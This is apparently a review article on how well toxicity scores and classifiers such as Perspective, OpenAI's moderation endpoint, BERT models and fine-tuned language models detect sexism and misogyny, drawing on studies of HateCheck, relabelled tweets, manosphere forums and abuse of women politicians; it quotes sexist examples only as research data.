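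The published percentages are consistent with 63 misses in total, 30 of them about women. If those counts are right, GPT-3.5 missed about 8% of the hateful cases about women and 1.5% of those about other groups. That gap would be similar to Hy4's, though these cases include slurs that differ from group to group.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and found that they were worst at detecting hate against women, with an average AUC of 0.57, only slightly better than chance. The figure for LGBTQ+ people was 0.69. This evidence is less direct because the wording apparently differed between groups, so hate against women may just have been harder to recognise in that test.

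Fasching and Lelkes kept the wording fixed and changed only the group named, testing seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective, on more than 1.3 million sentences. The average score for hateful sentences was 0.77 for groups defined by gender, 0.79 for race and 0.82 for sexual orientation. These averages can't show whether women fared worse, because the gender category combines nine terms and the full list of groups includes slurs as well as neutral names. Scores also varied by system. Identical hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 with Perspective.

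OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a clear exception to the pattern of missed hate. In *Classification is a RAG problem*, Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) ran HateCheck on it in spring 2025, using only the endpoint's hate categories. It caught all 2,563 hateful cases, so it missed no more hate against one group than against another, and it wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless cases. HateCheck had been public for years by then, so the endpoint may have been trained on its sentences. If so, the result overstates how well the endpoint does on new text.

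Willats and colleagues work for Contextual AI and were comparing these services with their own product. They also found that Perspective had changed since 2020. Its identity attack score now missed 19% of the hateful cases, up from about 10%, but wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless ones, down from 52%. An audit of a live service can therefore go out of date even if the service's name and the researchers' threshold stay the same.

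GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about the models that Western companies now sell. The gap also varied widely among Wang and Song's four models, so a site would do better to test the model it uses. It can do this with HateCheck, which is free, and the comparison needs only a few thousand short queries.

### Sentences that fit every group

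HateCheck's cases are in English, average nine words, and include no surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues left out humour, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and kept only sentences on which annotators almost always agreed. Because the test is easy, a high score is weak evidence of how a model handles real posts, as Röttger and colleagues warn, but failures are hard to excuse.

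For sexism, the more serious problem is that each template has to make sense for all seven groups. "[Group] are disgusting" does, but "A lady shouldn't have to drive at night" would have a different and unclear meaning if it were about Muslims. Benevolent sexism depends on ideas specific to women, so a test that changes only the group will contain very little of it. Röttger and colleagues suggest adding misogynistic stereotypes to HateCheck, but those sentences would have no equivalents for the other groups, so the comparison would no longer be controlled.

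Jin and colleagues offer some evidence about milder hostility. They used a language model to rate how warm each sentence written by GPT-3.5 was towards its target and how competent it made the target seem. Some of the hateful sentences about women and disabled people scored very low on competence but were less cold than the other hateful sentences. One example the researchers rated neither warm nor cold said women were too emotional and irrational to make good decisions.

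They then sorted all the sentences into ten clusters by these two ratings. Perspective was most accurate on the clusters with the strongest ratings and least accurate on those close to neutral, and the other classifiers followed a similar trend. The analysis is rough because the ratings came from a model and there were only ten clusters. But it suggests that classifiers may miss more hostility to women in less blunt writing than the gaps on HateCheck's blunt sentences indicate.

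## Toxicity scores compared with human labels of sexism

Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck's sentences themselves, so results on them can't show how toxicity scores relate to sexism in real posts. Researchers study this by having people label real texts for sexism and comparing the labels with the scores. The most thorough comparison is *Call me sexist, but* (Samory, Sen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first defined what the labels should mean.

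### A codebook from psychological scales

Samory and colleagues thought that earlier datasets each covered only part of sexism and seldom tied their labels to any theory. They therefore collected statements from 29 questionnaires, the oldest from 1936, that psychologists have used to measure sexism or related attitudes. After removing duplicates and statements specific to one country or culture, they had 764 statements, of which 536 were sexist and 228 expressed the opposite view.

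Five crowd workers labelled each statement, and the majority label matched the questionnaire's for 743 of them (97%). The statements are neutral in tone, so people can evidently recognise sexism without rude words. Most of the 21 exceptions were about men or were benevolently sexist.

One of the researchers then sorted the sexist statements from seven of the questionnaires into four kinds of content:

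- rules about how women and men should behave, such as that a woman shouldn't seem cleverer than the man she is dating
- stereotypes and comparisons, such as "Men are better leaders than women"
- approval of inequality, such as preferring men for certain jobs
- denial that women still face inequality, or rejection of feminism

The second part of the codebook covers phrasing, which can be civil, uncivil and sexist, or uncivil but not sexist. Annotators judged content and phrasing separately, and a text counted as sexist if either one was sexist.

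### Relabelling the older datasets

Samory and colleagues applied the codebook to Waseem and Hovy's tweets and to the benevolently sexist tweets that Jha and Mamidi added to that dataset in 2017. They also collected new tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". They deleted the phrase before showing the tweets to annotators, because annotators in a pilot study had assumed that whatever followed it was sexist. Five workers who had passed a test on the codebook labeled each tweet, and the researchers kept the majority label.

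| Source | Original label | Tweets relabelled | Sexist under the codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexist (the "hostile" set) | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Jha and Mamidi | Benevolently sexist | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Waseem and Hovy | Neither sexist nor racist | 678 | 8 (1%) |
| "Call me sexist, but" | None | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |

About two thirds of the tweets that earlier researchers had labelled sexist were not sexist by this standard. Many in the hostile set were merely abusive. In one, the writer hoped that a bus would hit a woman on television called Kat and then reverse over her, which is vicious but has nothing to do with her sex. Jha and Mamidi had searched for phrases and hashtags that often accompany benevolent sexism, and the search also returned tweets that used them for other purposes.

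Some of the older labels may still be right, and the 27% is probably too low. The workers' option for non-sexist content read "not a direct statement of sexist opinion", so they may have chosen it for sexist jokes and hints. They also saw each tweet without its conversation, and when they labeled the questionnaire statements, they made the most mistakes on benevolent sexism. Still, Samory and colleagues seem right that earlier annotators had confused abuse with sexism. A dataset with that confusion would make a toxicity classifier look much better at detecting sexism than it is.

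### Perspective against a list of gendered words

Samory and colleagues used the new labels to test how well Perspective's toxicity score identified sexist texts. They chose the score threshold that best separated sexist from non-sexist texts in the training data. For comparison, they used a crude rule that classifies a text as sexist if it contains any gendered word, such as "mother" or "waitress".

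Perspective did worse than this word-list rule on every social media dataset. It also did worse than the three kinds of model that the researchers trained on the labels. Noisy labels can't explain why it did worse than the word list, because the researchers scored both against the same labels.

The rule's success is partly an accident of the data. Samory and colleagues measured performance with macro F1. For one class of texts, F1 combines precision P (the share of flagged texts that belong to the class) with recall R (the share of the class that gets flagged):

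F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the sexist and non-sexist classes. Even with the original labels on the older tweets, the rule reached 73%, because the sexist and non-sexist tweets were largely about different topics. A list of gendered words would do much worse in a discussion of a topic like maternity care, where nearly every comment would contain one.

Perspective's poor result also depended on the mixture of texts. Within the benevolent set, sexist tweets had higher toxicity scores than non-sexist ones. But they had lower scores than the non-sexist tweets in the hostile set, which included abuse like the tweet about the bus. An example with invented average scores shows why this matters:

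| | Sexist texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| Polite corpus | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Hostile corpus | 0.70 | 0.55 |

In both corpora, sexist texts score 0.15 higher on average than the others, so toxicity scores do rise with sexism. But if each corpus had 100 sexist and 100 non-sexist texts, and every text got the average score for its kind, a threshold of 0.5 would flag all 200 texts in the hostile corpus and none in the polite one. It would catch half the sexist texts and wrongly flag half the others, which is no better than chance.

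Other thresholds do better, but none works well for both corpora. At 0.6, the classifier flags all the sexist texts in the hostile corpus and no harmless ones, but misses every sexist text in the polite corpus. At 0.2, it flags every sexist text but also the 100 harmless texts in the hostile corpus. Either way, it classifies 75% of the texts correctly. Using 0.2 for the polite corpus and 0.6 for the hostile one would classify every text correctly. The AUC is 1 within each corpus but 0.75 for the two together, because the sexist texts in the polite corpus score below the harmless ones in the hostile corpus.

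Pooling the corpora can even reverse the relationship. If the polite corpus had 160 sexist texts and 40 others, and the hostile corpus had 40 sexist texts and 160 others, the sexist texts would have an average toxicity score of 0.38 across both corpora and the others 0.47. Someone who looked only at the pooled texts would conclude that sexism goes with lower toxicity, although the opposite is true in each corpus.

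Real scores vary much more within each group, so separate thresholds would not give perfect results, but the best threshold does differ between platforms. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) compares Perspective with human labels of toxicity in communities devoted to otome games, romance games made mainly for women. The threshold with the highest F1 was 0.28 on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and 0.20 on Reddit. Even at those thresholds, F1 was only 0.45 on Weibo and 0.30 on Reddit. Since the best thresholds were far below 0.7 even for toxicity, which Perspective is meant to detect, there is little reason to expect a borrowed threshold of 0.7 to work for sexism.

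Samory and colleagues conclude that toxicity scores may capture sexist phrasing but not sexist content. Their results fit this conclusion, but most of the tweets they studied were civil, so they contained little sexist phrasing that Perspective could detect.

Formal debates also contain a good deal of civil sexism. For *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, annotators labelled speeches for hostile and benevolent sexism and for the speaker's stance. They found sexism in 36 of the 96 speeches labelled "for" (38%) and 23 of the 30 labelled "against" (77%). Nearly all the sexism in the "for" speeches was purely benevolent, so a measure that detected only hostile sexism would find it in 3% of them and in 70% of the "against" speeches. The difference between the two sides would then be more than twentyfold instead of twofold. Nobody tested toxicity scores on these speeches, but the scores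 might well miss most of the hostile sexism too, because members of Parliament seldom swear in debate.

### Small edits that remove the sexism

To test whether classifiers respond to what a text claims and not only to its vocabulary, Samory and colleagues asked crowd workers to make sexist texts non-sexist by changing them as little as possible. For example, a worker could turn "women are usually not as smart as men" into "women are usually not as tall as men". Other workers checked the edited texts, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist, which left more than 2,200. Researchers call such texts adversarial examples because they are meant to make a model fail.

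A logistic regression model trained on the older tweets had a macro F1 of about 90% on similar tweets, but less than 70% when edited texts replaced the ordinary non-sexist ones. The rule about gendered words would also fail on the example above, because both versions mention women and men. A toxicity score probably wouldn't help much either, since the edit barely changes how rude the sentence is.

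Samory and colleagues then tried adversarial training, replacing half the non-sexist training examples with edited texts. The models did better on edited texts and no worse on the originals. The words they relied on also changed. In the original data, "kat" was one of the strongest signs that a tweet was not sexist, because so many tweets abused her in non-sexist ways. After adversarial training, "kat" dropped out of the top five, and "people", "kid" and "person" took the first three places. The models were still relying on words, but these three are more sensible signs that a text isn't about gender.

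The questionnaire statements were the hardest test. The best model trained on other texts, a version of BERT, had a macro F1 of 60% on the statements without adversarial training and 63% with it. Even models trained on some of the statements and tested on the rest reached only 72%. The crowd workers' majority vote had matched the labels of 97% of the same statements. Accuracy and F1 are slightly different measures, but that doesn't explain such a large gap. These models date from 2020, and current language models would probably do much better. The result mainly shows that sexism in neutral language was hard to detect, even for models trained to find it.

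### Five thousand tweets about Amber Heard

Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, looked at a single case in more detail. In 2016 the actress Amber Heard accused Johnny Depp, then her husband, of domestic violence, and the dispute led to years of abuse on Twitter. Strathern and Pfeffer collected 266,579 tweets from 2019 to 2021 that mentioned Heard's account and labelled the 5,000 most retweeted.

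Their scheme has eleven classes of misogyny. Four are explicit, such as personal insults and calls for punishment. Seven are implicit, such as sarcasm, distrust and speculation about motives. A tweet with both kinds counted as explicit. They then obtained Perspective's toxicity scores:

| Label | Share of tweets | Mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit misogyny | 35.6% | 0.572 |
| Implicit misogyny | 30.3% | 0.493 |
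| Other | 34.1% | 0.193 |

Scores for explicit misogyny peaked above 0.7, the threshold Strathern and Pfeffer used as their standard. Scores for implicit misogyny were spread almost evenly from low to high, so no threshold would flag most of it without also flagging a lot of other text.

Two of Strathern and Pfeffer's examples show how much wording affects toxicity scores. A tweet calmly thanking Heard for proving that nobody will take male victims seriously scored 0.28. Another, joking that people would always remember Heard for fouling Depp's bed, scored 0.69. Strathern and Pfeffer consider the first a cynical attack on Heard and on women generally, but say the second could be read as funny and attribute its high score to a single word.

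In the table, even implicit misogyny scored 0.30 higher for toxicity on average than the comparison tweets, but this was an easy test of whether toxicity separates misogyny from other tweets. The comparison tweets supported Heard, were neutral or advertised something, and one of the study's own tables calls the whole group "Marketing/PR". Any angry tweet would probably score higher than a film advertisement, whether or not it was misogynistic. A harder test would have compared misogynistic tweets about Heard with equally angry tweets about Depp.

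The codes are also very broad. "Demonstration of power" includes any statement of support for the man, such as a tweet about a demonstration for Depp outside a film studio. "Allegation" includes offering facts that contradict the woman's account. "@realamberheard is not a victim, she is the perpetrator" also counts as misogyny. Some people surely wrote such things out of contempt for women, but others may simply have believed Depp. The labels therefore come close to separating Heard's critics from everyone else.

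This probably explains why Strathern and Pfeffer found almost no false positives. If nearly all hostile tweets about Heard count as misogyny, a tweet with a high toxicity score will nearly always be labelled misogynistic too. The annotators agreed well (alpha between 0.74 and 0.87), but this only shows that they applied the scheme consistently. One of them had helped to design the scheme and also settled the final labels.

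Comparing explicit with implicit misogyny is more useful, because both groups consist of hostile tweets. The true gap is probably larger than 0.08, because tweets that also contained explicit misogyny apparently counted towards the implicit classes, which would have raised the implicit average. The two group averages equal the unweighted means of the four explicit and seven implicit class averages. Sarcasm had the lowest class average, at 0.356, and gendered personal attacks had the highest, at 0.619. However, the annotators also looked at pictures, links and videos, which Perspective couldn't process, so some of the low scores may belong to tweets whose hostility wasn't in the text.

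### Stereotype scores and sentences written to fool Perspective

If toxicity is the wrong thing to measure, another score might track sexism better. Liu (2024) developed a stereotype score in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language*. Two annotators chose the most and least stereotypical sentences from sets of four. Liu converted their choices into scores from −1 to 1 for 2,976 sentences and trained language models to predict them. The best model's predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.81.

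Liu then ran the models and Perspective on Samory and colleagues' data and plotted 400 sexist and 400 non-sexist texts. Toxicity scores did not separate the two groups, but the sexist texts tended to have higher stereotype scores. This supports the original result but isn't independent evidence, because it uses the same texts and labels.

The advantage of stereotype scores is also less certain than it appears in the plots. Liu found no significant difference in stereotype scores among texts with low toxicity, where an alternative to toxicity would be most useful. The models may also have learned to give higher scores to any sentence that mentions women. The list of gendered words had already done well on this dataset, so Liu would have needed to compare the models with that list to rule this out.

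Samory and colleagues give F1 scores, Strathern and Pfeffer give averages, and Liu gives scatter plots. None of these studies reports a correlation or an AUC for toxicity and sexism, so their results are hard to combine into one estimate of how strong the relationship is.

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, report more dramatic figures from SASS, a benchmark of 250 short English texts in ten categories. The researchers rated how toxic each text was. The table shows their average ratings and Perspective's average scores for five of the categories.

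| Category | Human rating | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 78.7% | 22.2% |
| Sexual harassment | 80.0% | 21.9% |
| Stereotyping | 81.4% | 31.7% |
| Neutral | 0.7% | 10.4% |
| Harmless, but likely to look toxic | 5.4% | 80.9% |

"Boys are better at math than girls, it's just a fact" scored 0.25, and a remark that someone was too beautiful for a particular job scored 0.24. But all 18 harmless sentences with swear words scored above 0.5.

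These gaps can't show how often Perspective misses sexism, because Piedras and colleagues designed the sentences to be toxic but score low. For each category, they wrote 15 examples while checking Perspective's scores, keeping only toxic ones that scored below 0.5. They wrote another ten without checking the scores, but used what they had learned from the first 15. The three researchers also supplied the human ratings, assuming that the writer meant harm and that the context made the sentence worse. Without those assumptions, many readers might find one of their examples of misogyny, "It's weird how she's taller than her husband", no worse than tactless.

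SASS does show that misogynistic sentences with low toxicity scores are easy to write. It also contains the same pattern as the two-corpus example. Perspective gave the misogynistic sentences about twice the average score of the neutral ones, even though the researchers had tried to keep those scores low. But harmless sentences with swearing scored far higher than either group, so a threshold low enough to catch the misogynistic sentences would also flag all the harmless ones with swearing.

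The same problem occurs with antisemitism. Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, used Perspective to score about 3,600 German posts from Telegram and Twitter. Explicit antisemitism had median scores between 0.56 and 0.83, depending on the Perspective attribute. Coded antisemitism, such as talk of a "financial elite", had medians between 0.29 and 0.53. Posts that criticised antisemitism scored highest on almost every attribute.

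That last result may be partly due to where the posts came from. Most of the critical posts came from Twitter and nearly all the approving ones from Telegram, and the Twitter posts were more toxic overall. But the platform can't be the whole explanation. When Mihaljević and Steffen compared single sentences on the same subject, a critical one without any abusive language scored above 0.9 for identity attack, and an approving one scored below 0.2.

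### A general classifier on a newer dataset

Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, tested whether models that recognise harmful language in general can also recognise misogyny. Gajewska trained two Polish versions of BERT on comments from Wykop, a Polish social network. The models did well on other Wykop comments, with macro F1 scores of 0.875 and 0.830, but their scores fell to 0.568 and 0.507 on Facebook comments about Anna Lewandowska, a well-known influencer. The weaker model classified 52% of the Facebook comments correctly, which is little better than guessing because about half of them were neutral.

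Training the same models on other comments about Lewandowska raised their scores to 0.753 and 0.760, so they could learn the task. A model trained on broader safety data, but on none of these comments, reached 0.686. A general classifier can therefore transfer fairly well to misogyny, and its training data seems to matter a good deal.

The large drop may not be due to misogyny alone, because the website and the topic also changed. The test set had only 174 comments, so the accuracy figures are uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The labels are also open to question, because two language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3, assigned them and an expert decided only where they disagreed. When the expert independently labelled 100 comments, GPT-5.5's labels matched the expert's on 79 and Grok-4.3's on 73. Gajewska's example of a gender stereotype is a saying that you can take a village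 woman out of the barn but not the barn out of her, which seems to be at least as much about class.

Human labels also have limits, because annotators disagree. In *Misogyny classification of German newspaper forum comments* (Petrak and Krenn, 2022), seven experienced moderators and a language expert graded 6,600 comments from an Austrian newspaper's site on a scale from 0 (no misogyny) to 4 (extreme). When one annotator saw some misogyny in a comment, a second also did about 78% of the time. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.60 on whether a comment was misogynistic at all, but only 0.36 on the exact grade.

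Disagreement among the moderators limits how strongly any score can correlate with their labels. If the alpha of 0.60 measures the reliability of one moderator's labels, then even a perfect measure of the moderators' shared judgement would correlate with those labels at only about √0.60, or 0.77. A modest correlation is therefore partly due to noise in the labels. Averaging several moderators' labels would raise the limit.

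### Abuse of women in public life

Women in politics and journalism receive a lot of abuse online, and researchers have often used toxicity scores or word lists to measure it. But the people who receive the most abuse may not be those who receive the most sexist abuse. *Online Abuse of UK MPs in 2015 and 2017* (2018) reports that male members of Parliament (MPs) received more abuse than female ones. In *MP Twitter Engagement and Abuse Post-first COVID-19 Lockdown in the UK*, Farrell et al. (2021) searched for sexist language about an MP's gender, and only four men appeared on their list of the main targets, although most MPs were men. Part of this difference arises because most sexist insults are words for women.

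ParityBOT, a program that responded to abuse of women candidates during elections in Canada, New Zealand and the United States, used Perspective to score 12.7 million tweets (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021, *#ContextMatters*). It posted an encouraging tweet when a score passed a high threshold, usually 0.9 or more.

The bot rarely flagged some of the best-known insults. Critics of Catherine McKenna, then Canada's environment minister, called her "Climate Barbie", which has a toxicity score of 0.06. The bot flagged 24 of the 471 tweets containing the phrase. It flagged 24 of 685 tweets that called Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, "Cindy", and 14 of 589 that called Kamala Harris "Commala".

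Comer and colleagues count the tweets that scored below the threshold as false negatives, which is probably too strict. Some users may have quoted the names to object to them, and "Commala" mocks Harris's Indian name more than her sex. The high threshold also made misses more likely, but no reasonable threshold would flag a phrase that scores 0.06. To see the insult, a reader has to know who McKenna is and what calling a minister a doll implies. Crescenzi, Muti and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *RAGing Against Misogyny* that understanding implicit misogyny often takes background knowledge.

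The counts also suggest that toxicity was a weak but not useless sign of sexism. The bot flagged 5.1% of the "Climate Barbie" tweets, compared with 2.2% of all tweets to McKenna, presumably because people who used the nickname were more likely to add something ruder. A researcher with enough tweets could detect that difference, but a moderator who relied on the scores would miss about 95% of the tweets with the nickname.

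High scores were not very reliable either. Three people reviewed 355 of the tweets the bot had flagged in New Zealand and judged only 52% of them toxic. They were told to call a tweet toxic only if they felt quite certain, which would have lowered the figure. They also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22). Even so, about half the bot's encouraging tweets in New Zealand were probably responses to tweets that these reviewers wouldn't have called abusive.

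Classifiers sometimes wrongly flag people who are defending women. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* tests five small open language models on tweets to female MPs around events such as a newspaper's claim that Angela Rayner crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract the prime minister. The models often labelled anti-sexist tweets as sexist, because these tweets share much of the vocabulary and anger of the tweets they answer. The study did not test Perspective, but Perspective's trouble with counter-speech in HateCheck suggests it would make similar mistakes.

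### Toxicity scores as a first filter

The best argument for using toxicity scores is that a first filter can be useful without measuring sexism, as long as it selects a set of texts with much more hostile abuse than a random sample would have. People can then spend their time reading that set.

*A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (Delisle, Kalaitzis and colleagues, 2019) reports on Amnesty International's Troll Patrol project, which studied tweets that mentioned 778 women, including most female British MPs and nearly all the women in the US Congress. More than 4,500 volunteers labelled 157,000 tweets as abusive, problematic or neither, and three experts labelled a smaller set. The researchers counted both abusive and problematic tweets as abuse, and weighted the results to represent all tweets that mentioned these women.

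| Judge | Compared with | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Volunteers | 45% | 41% | 0.43 |
| BERT, trained for this task | Volunteers | 35% | 57% | 0.43 |
| Perspective | Experts | 29% | 52% | 0.38 |
| BERT, trained for this task | Experts | 50% | 44% | 0.47 |
| Volunteers | Experts | 41% | 53% | 0.46 |

Perspective had the same F1 as a model trained specifically for the task when measured against the volunteers' labels, although that model did somewhat better on average across all thresholds. When measured against the experts' labels, Perspective caught about as much abuse as the volunteers did but raised more false alarms.

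Suppose that 700 of 10,000 tweets to women politicians are abusive. At 45% precision and 41% recall, Perspective would flag about 640 tweets, and about 290 of them would be abusive. That is more than six times the 45 or so that someone would find by reading 640 tweets at random, and the filter costs almost nothing to run on millions of tweets. It would greatly help a politician's staff or a small news site, whether or not the abuse mentions the target's sex. A woman who gets a hundred threats a day has good reason to want them hidden, even if they would have been equally offensive to a man.

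Samory and colleagues' results also fit this use. Within the benevolent set, the sexist tweets had higher toxicity scores than the others, so sorting a single forum's comments by score may bring some of the sexist ones to the top. The two-corpus problem mostly disappears if a site chooses a threshold using its own comments instead of borrowing one from elsewhere.

But in the same example, the filter would miss about 410 of the 700 abusive tweets. The labels are also for abuse in general, so these figures are weak evidence about sexism in particular. The filter would probably miss polite sexism more often than other abuse. Missing this many texts may be acceptable for moderation, provided that people read what the filter flags before anyone removes it. It usually isn't acceptable for research, because the number of flagged texts depends on how rudely people express their sexism as well as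 on how much of it there is. A site or a researcher can check how much the filter misses by having several people label a random sample of the texts it passed.

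## Toxicity scores as a measure of communities and language models

When a researcher compares two forums by their average toxicity scores, random errors in scoring individual comments tend to cancel out, but errors that lean one way do not. For example, Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Collecting more comments would not remove that bias from a comparison of German and English forums.

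### What averaging removes

Suppose a share p of a forum's comments is sexist, and a classifier flags a fraction a of the sexist comments and a fraction b of the others. The share of all comments it flags is then:

Flagged share = ap + b(1 − p) = b + (a − b)p

If a and b are the same in every forum, and a is larger than b, the flagged share rises in a straight line with p. Even a classifier that flags only 10% of sexist comments and 5% of the others will then rank forums correctly, given enough comments. It can fail when a and b differ between forums, as in this invented pair:

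| | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| Sexist comments | 20% | 10% |
| Flagged, of sexist comments | 30% | 70% |
| Flagged, of other comments | 5% | 15% |
| Flagged, of all comments | 10% | 20.5% |

Forum A has twice as much sexism but half as many flagged comments, because its members write more politely. With 10,000 comments from each forum, chance would typically move the flagged shares by less than half a percentage point, so the wrong ranking would look very reliable. Researchers can correct it by having people label a sample from each forum, estimating a and b from that sample, and solving the equation for p. For forum A, this gives (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.30 − 0.05), or 20%.

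### Anti-feminist communities

The largest comparison of this kind covers the manosphere, a loose network of online communities about men's grievances, many of them hostile to feminism. For *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*, Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) collected 28.8 million posts from six independent forums and 51 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums). They measured posts by Perspective's severe toxicity score, which is less sensitive to friendly swearing than the ordinary score, and by the share of a post's words that appear on a list of misogynistic terms published by Tracie Farrell and colleagues in 2019.

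The two measures gave broadly the same ranking. Incels ("involuntary celibates", mostly young men who feel rejected by women) and Men Going Their Own Way (MGTOW), who advocate giving up on women, scored highest on both. Men's rights activists were in the middle and pick-up artists at the bottom. The main exception was The Red Pill, a group of subreddits that mix dating advice with anti-feminism. Its toxicity was close to MGTOW's, but its use of listed words was closer to the men's rights activists'.

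This agreement is some evidence that toxicity can track misogyny across communities, but both measures depend heavily on vocabulary and could share the same errors. Pick-up artists teach techniques for seducing women, including insults meant to undermine a woman's confidence. They may rank low only because they discuss these techniques in milder words. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not have people label the posts for misogyny, so nobody can estimate a and b for each community.

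Average severe toxicity was higher on independent forums than on Reddit, but the use of listed words hardly differed. Pick-up artists averaged about 0.15 on Reddit and 0.20 on independent forums. After Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, members opened their own site, where the average was about 0.3, compared with 0.2 in the incel subreddits at the time of the ban. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the small difference in word use to a weakness of the word list, because it also gave ordinary-looking results for a site notorious for misogyny. But it's also possible that people on less moderated sites swear more while saying much the same things about women.

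Trott, Beckett and Paech (2020), in *Tuning out hate speech on Reddit*, ran Perspective on all 2,861 comments in the top ten threads of r/MGTOW, one of these communities. Fewer than 10% got the label "loud", the second-highest level of toxicity, and only 1% got the highest, "blaring". Reddit had nevertheless quarantined the forum for breaking its rules by early February 2020. The low percentages are consistent with the high rank that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found, since a community can be more toxic than its neighbours even if few of its comments score high enough for a moderator to notice.

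The low scores may not be errors under Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one likely to drive someone out of a discussion. A contemptuous remark about women will probably drive few people out of a forum whose members share the contempt. *Operationalising ‘toxicity’ in the manosphere* (2022), by the same three researchers, develops this point. It uses "incivility" for harm that members perceive within a community and "toxicity" for the community's capacity to harm people outside it. In those terms, r/MGTOW could be healthy internally and toxic externally, and Perspective mostly measures incivility. The distinction is useful, although it gives "toxicity" a meaning that no classifier's training labels have.

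### Changes over time

Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *The Radicalization Pipeline*, traced 195 active members of r/incels across Reddit and compared what each wrote before and after first taking part there. The average toxicity score rose both in their posts, which start discussions, and in their comments, which reply to other people. The researchers also used HateBERT to label each text as hateful or not, and found that the hateful share rose for posts but fell for comments.

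Bertani and colleagues suggest that members may have switched to subtler or coded language in their replies. If so, it is odd that the same replies became more toxic. Perhaps the two classifiers react to different words, but there is no way to tell without human labels. Members also moved towards subreddits about social issues, where discussion is more hostile, but this can't fully explain the increase because their toxicity rose within most topics too. Neither classifier was specific to hostility towards women, so the results are better evidence of growing rudeness than of growing misogyny.

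The study also shows that a score can be informative about groups but risky for judging individuals. Bertani and colleagues trained models to predict who would join r/incels, using toxicity, vocabulary and patterns of activity. The best model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 89% on samples with equal numbers of future members and other users. But the full data had 195 future members and 293,098 other users, so with the same error rates the model would correctly flag about 173 people and wrongly flag about 25,000. The researchers propose using such signals for early intervention, which would need a far more accurate model or a very mild intervention.

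An average can also stay the same while the total changes. In 2018 Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, which put a warning page in front of it and removed it from search results. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, measured misogyny with a word list and found that its average level barely changed. But existing members' activity fell by 52%, so they were probably posting about half as much misogyny.

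### Adding gender to the score

One response to these problems is to combine toxicity with a measure of whom the hostility is about. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure Online Sexism*, do this with the adjectives a community uses. Their index of toxicity towards women is an average over the adjectives that lean towards women:

Index = (1/n) × Σ (B × F × T)

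Here n is the number of such adjectives. T is the share of the adjective's sentences that a toxicity classifier flags. "Casual", for example, is neutral in most places but can get a high T in a forum that often discusses using women for casual sex. F is the share of other adjectives that appear less often. B measures how much more closely the community associates the adjective with words like "woman" and "mother" than with words like "man" and "father". To calculate B, the researchers used the community's own comments to train a model that places words used in similar contexts close together.

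They tested the index by adding more and more misogynistic comments to a set of neutral ones. The index's correlation with the amount of misogyny added was above 0.97. This was an easy test, because the neutral comments were all non-toxic and a plain toxicity average would have risen too. A harder test would have added the misogynistic comments to ones that were equally abusive but not misogynistic.

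The results for real subreddits were mixed. The index was high for The Red Pill and MGTOW, as expected, but also for r/IncelTear, whose members quote misogynistic posts to mock them. This is the counter-speech problem again, and averaging does not help because the community routinely quotes abuse. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise this explanation, but someone who used the index without knowing the forum would probably misread the score.

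### Two language models trained on two forums

Developers often evaluate a language model much like a forum, by collecting its outputs and summarising their toxicity scores. In *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023), Snoswell, Nelson and colleagues tested whether this method would reveal a known difference in misogyny between two subreddits for lonely people, r/Incels and r/ForeverAlone. Earlier qualitative research by Gillett and Suzor had found r/ForeverAlone much less misogynistic, partly because its members tended not to blame women for their troubles.

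The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Pythia, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, by training each one further on posts from one of the forums. After removing short posts and near-duplicates, they had 16,204 posts from r/Incels and 51,167 from r/ForeverAlone, and they used 70% of each set for training. Two r/Incels posts consisted largely of the letter E repeated thousands of times, in imitation of a screech. The first r/Incels model began every output with an E, so the researchers shortened the two posts and retrained both models.

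They then had each model complete sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test collection, generating 25 completions per opening. They scored the completions with Detoxify, the open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public data, and summarised the scores in two ways. They also counted completions containing at least one word from the Farrell list.

| Model | Average of the highest toxicity score for each prompt | Completions scoring above 0.5 | Completions with a listed word |
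|---|---|---|---|
| Original Pythia | 0.49 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Trained on r/Incels | 0.35 | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Trained on r/ForeverAlone | 0.77 | 9.1% | 5.5% |

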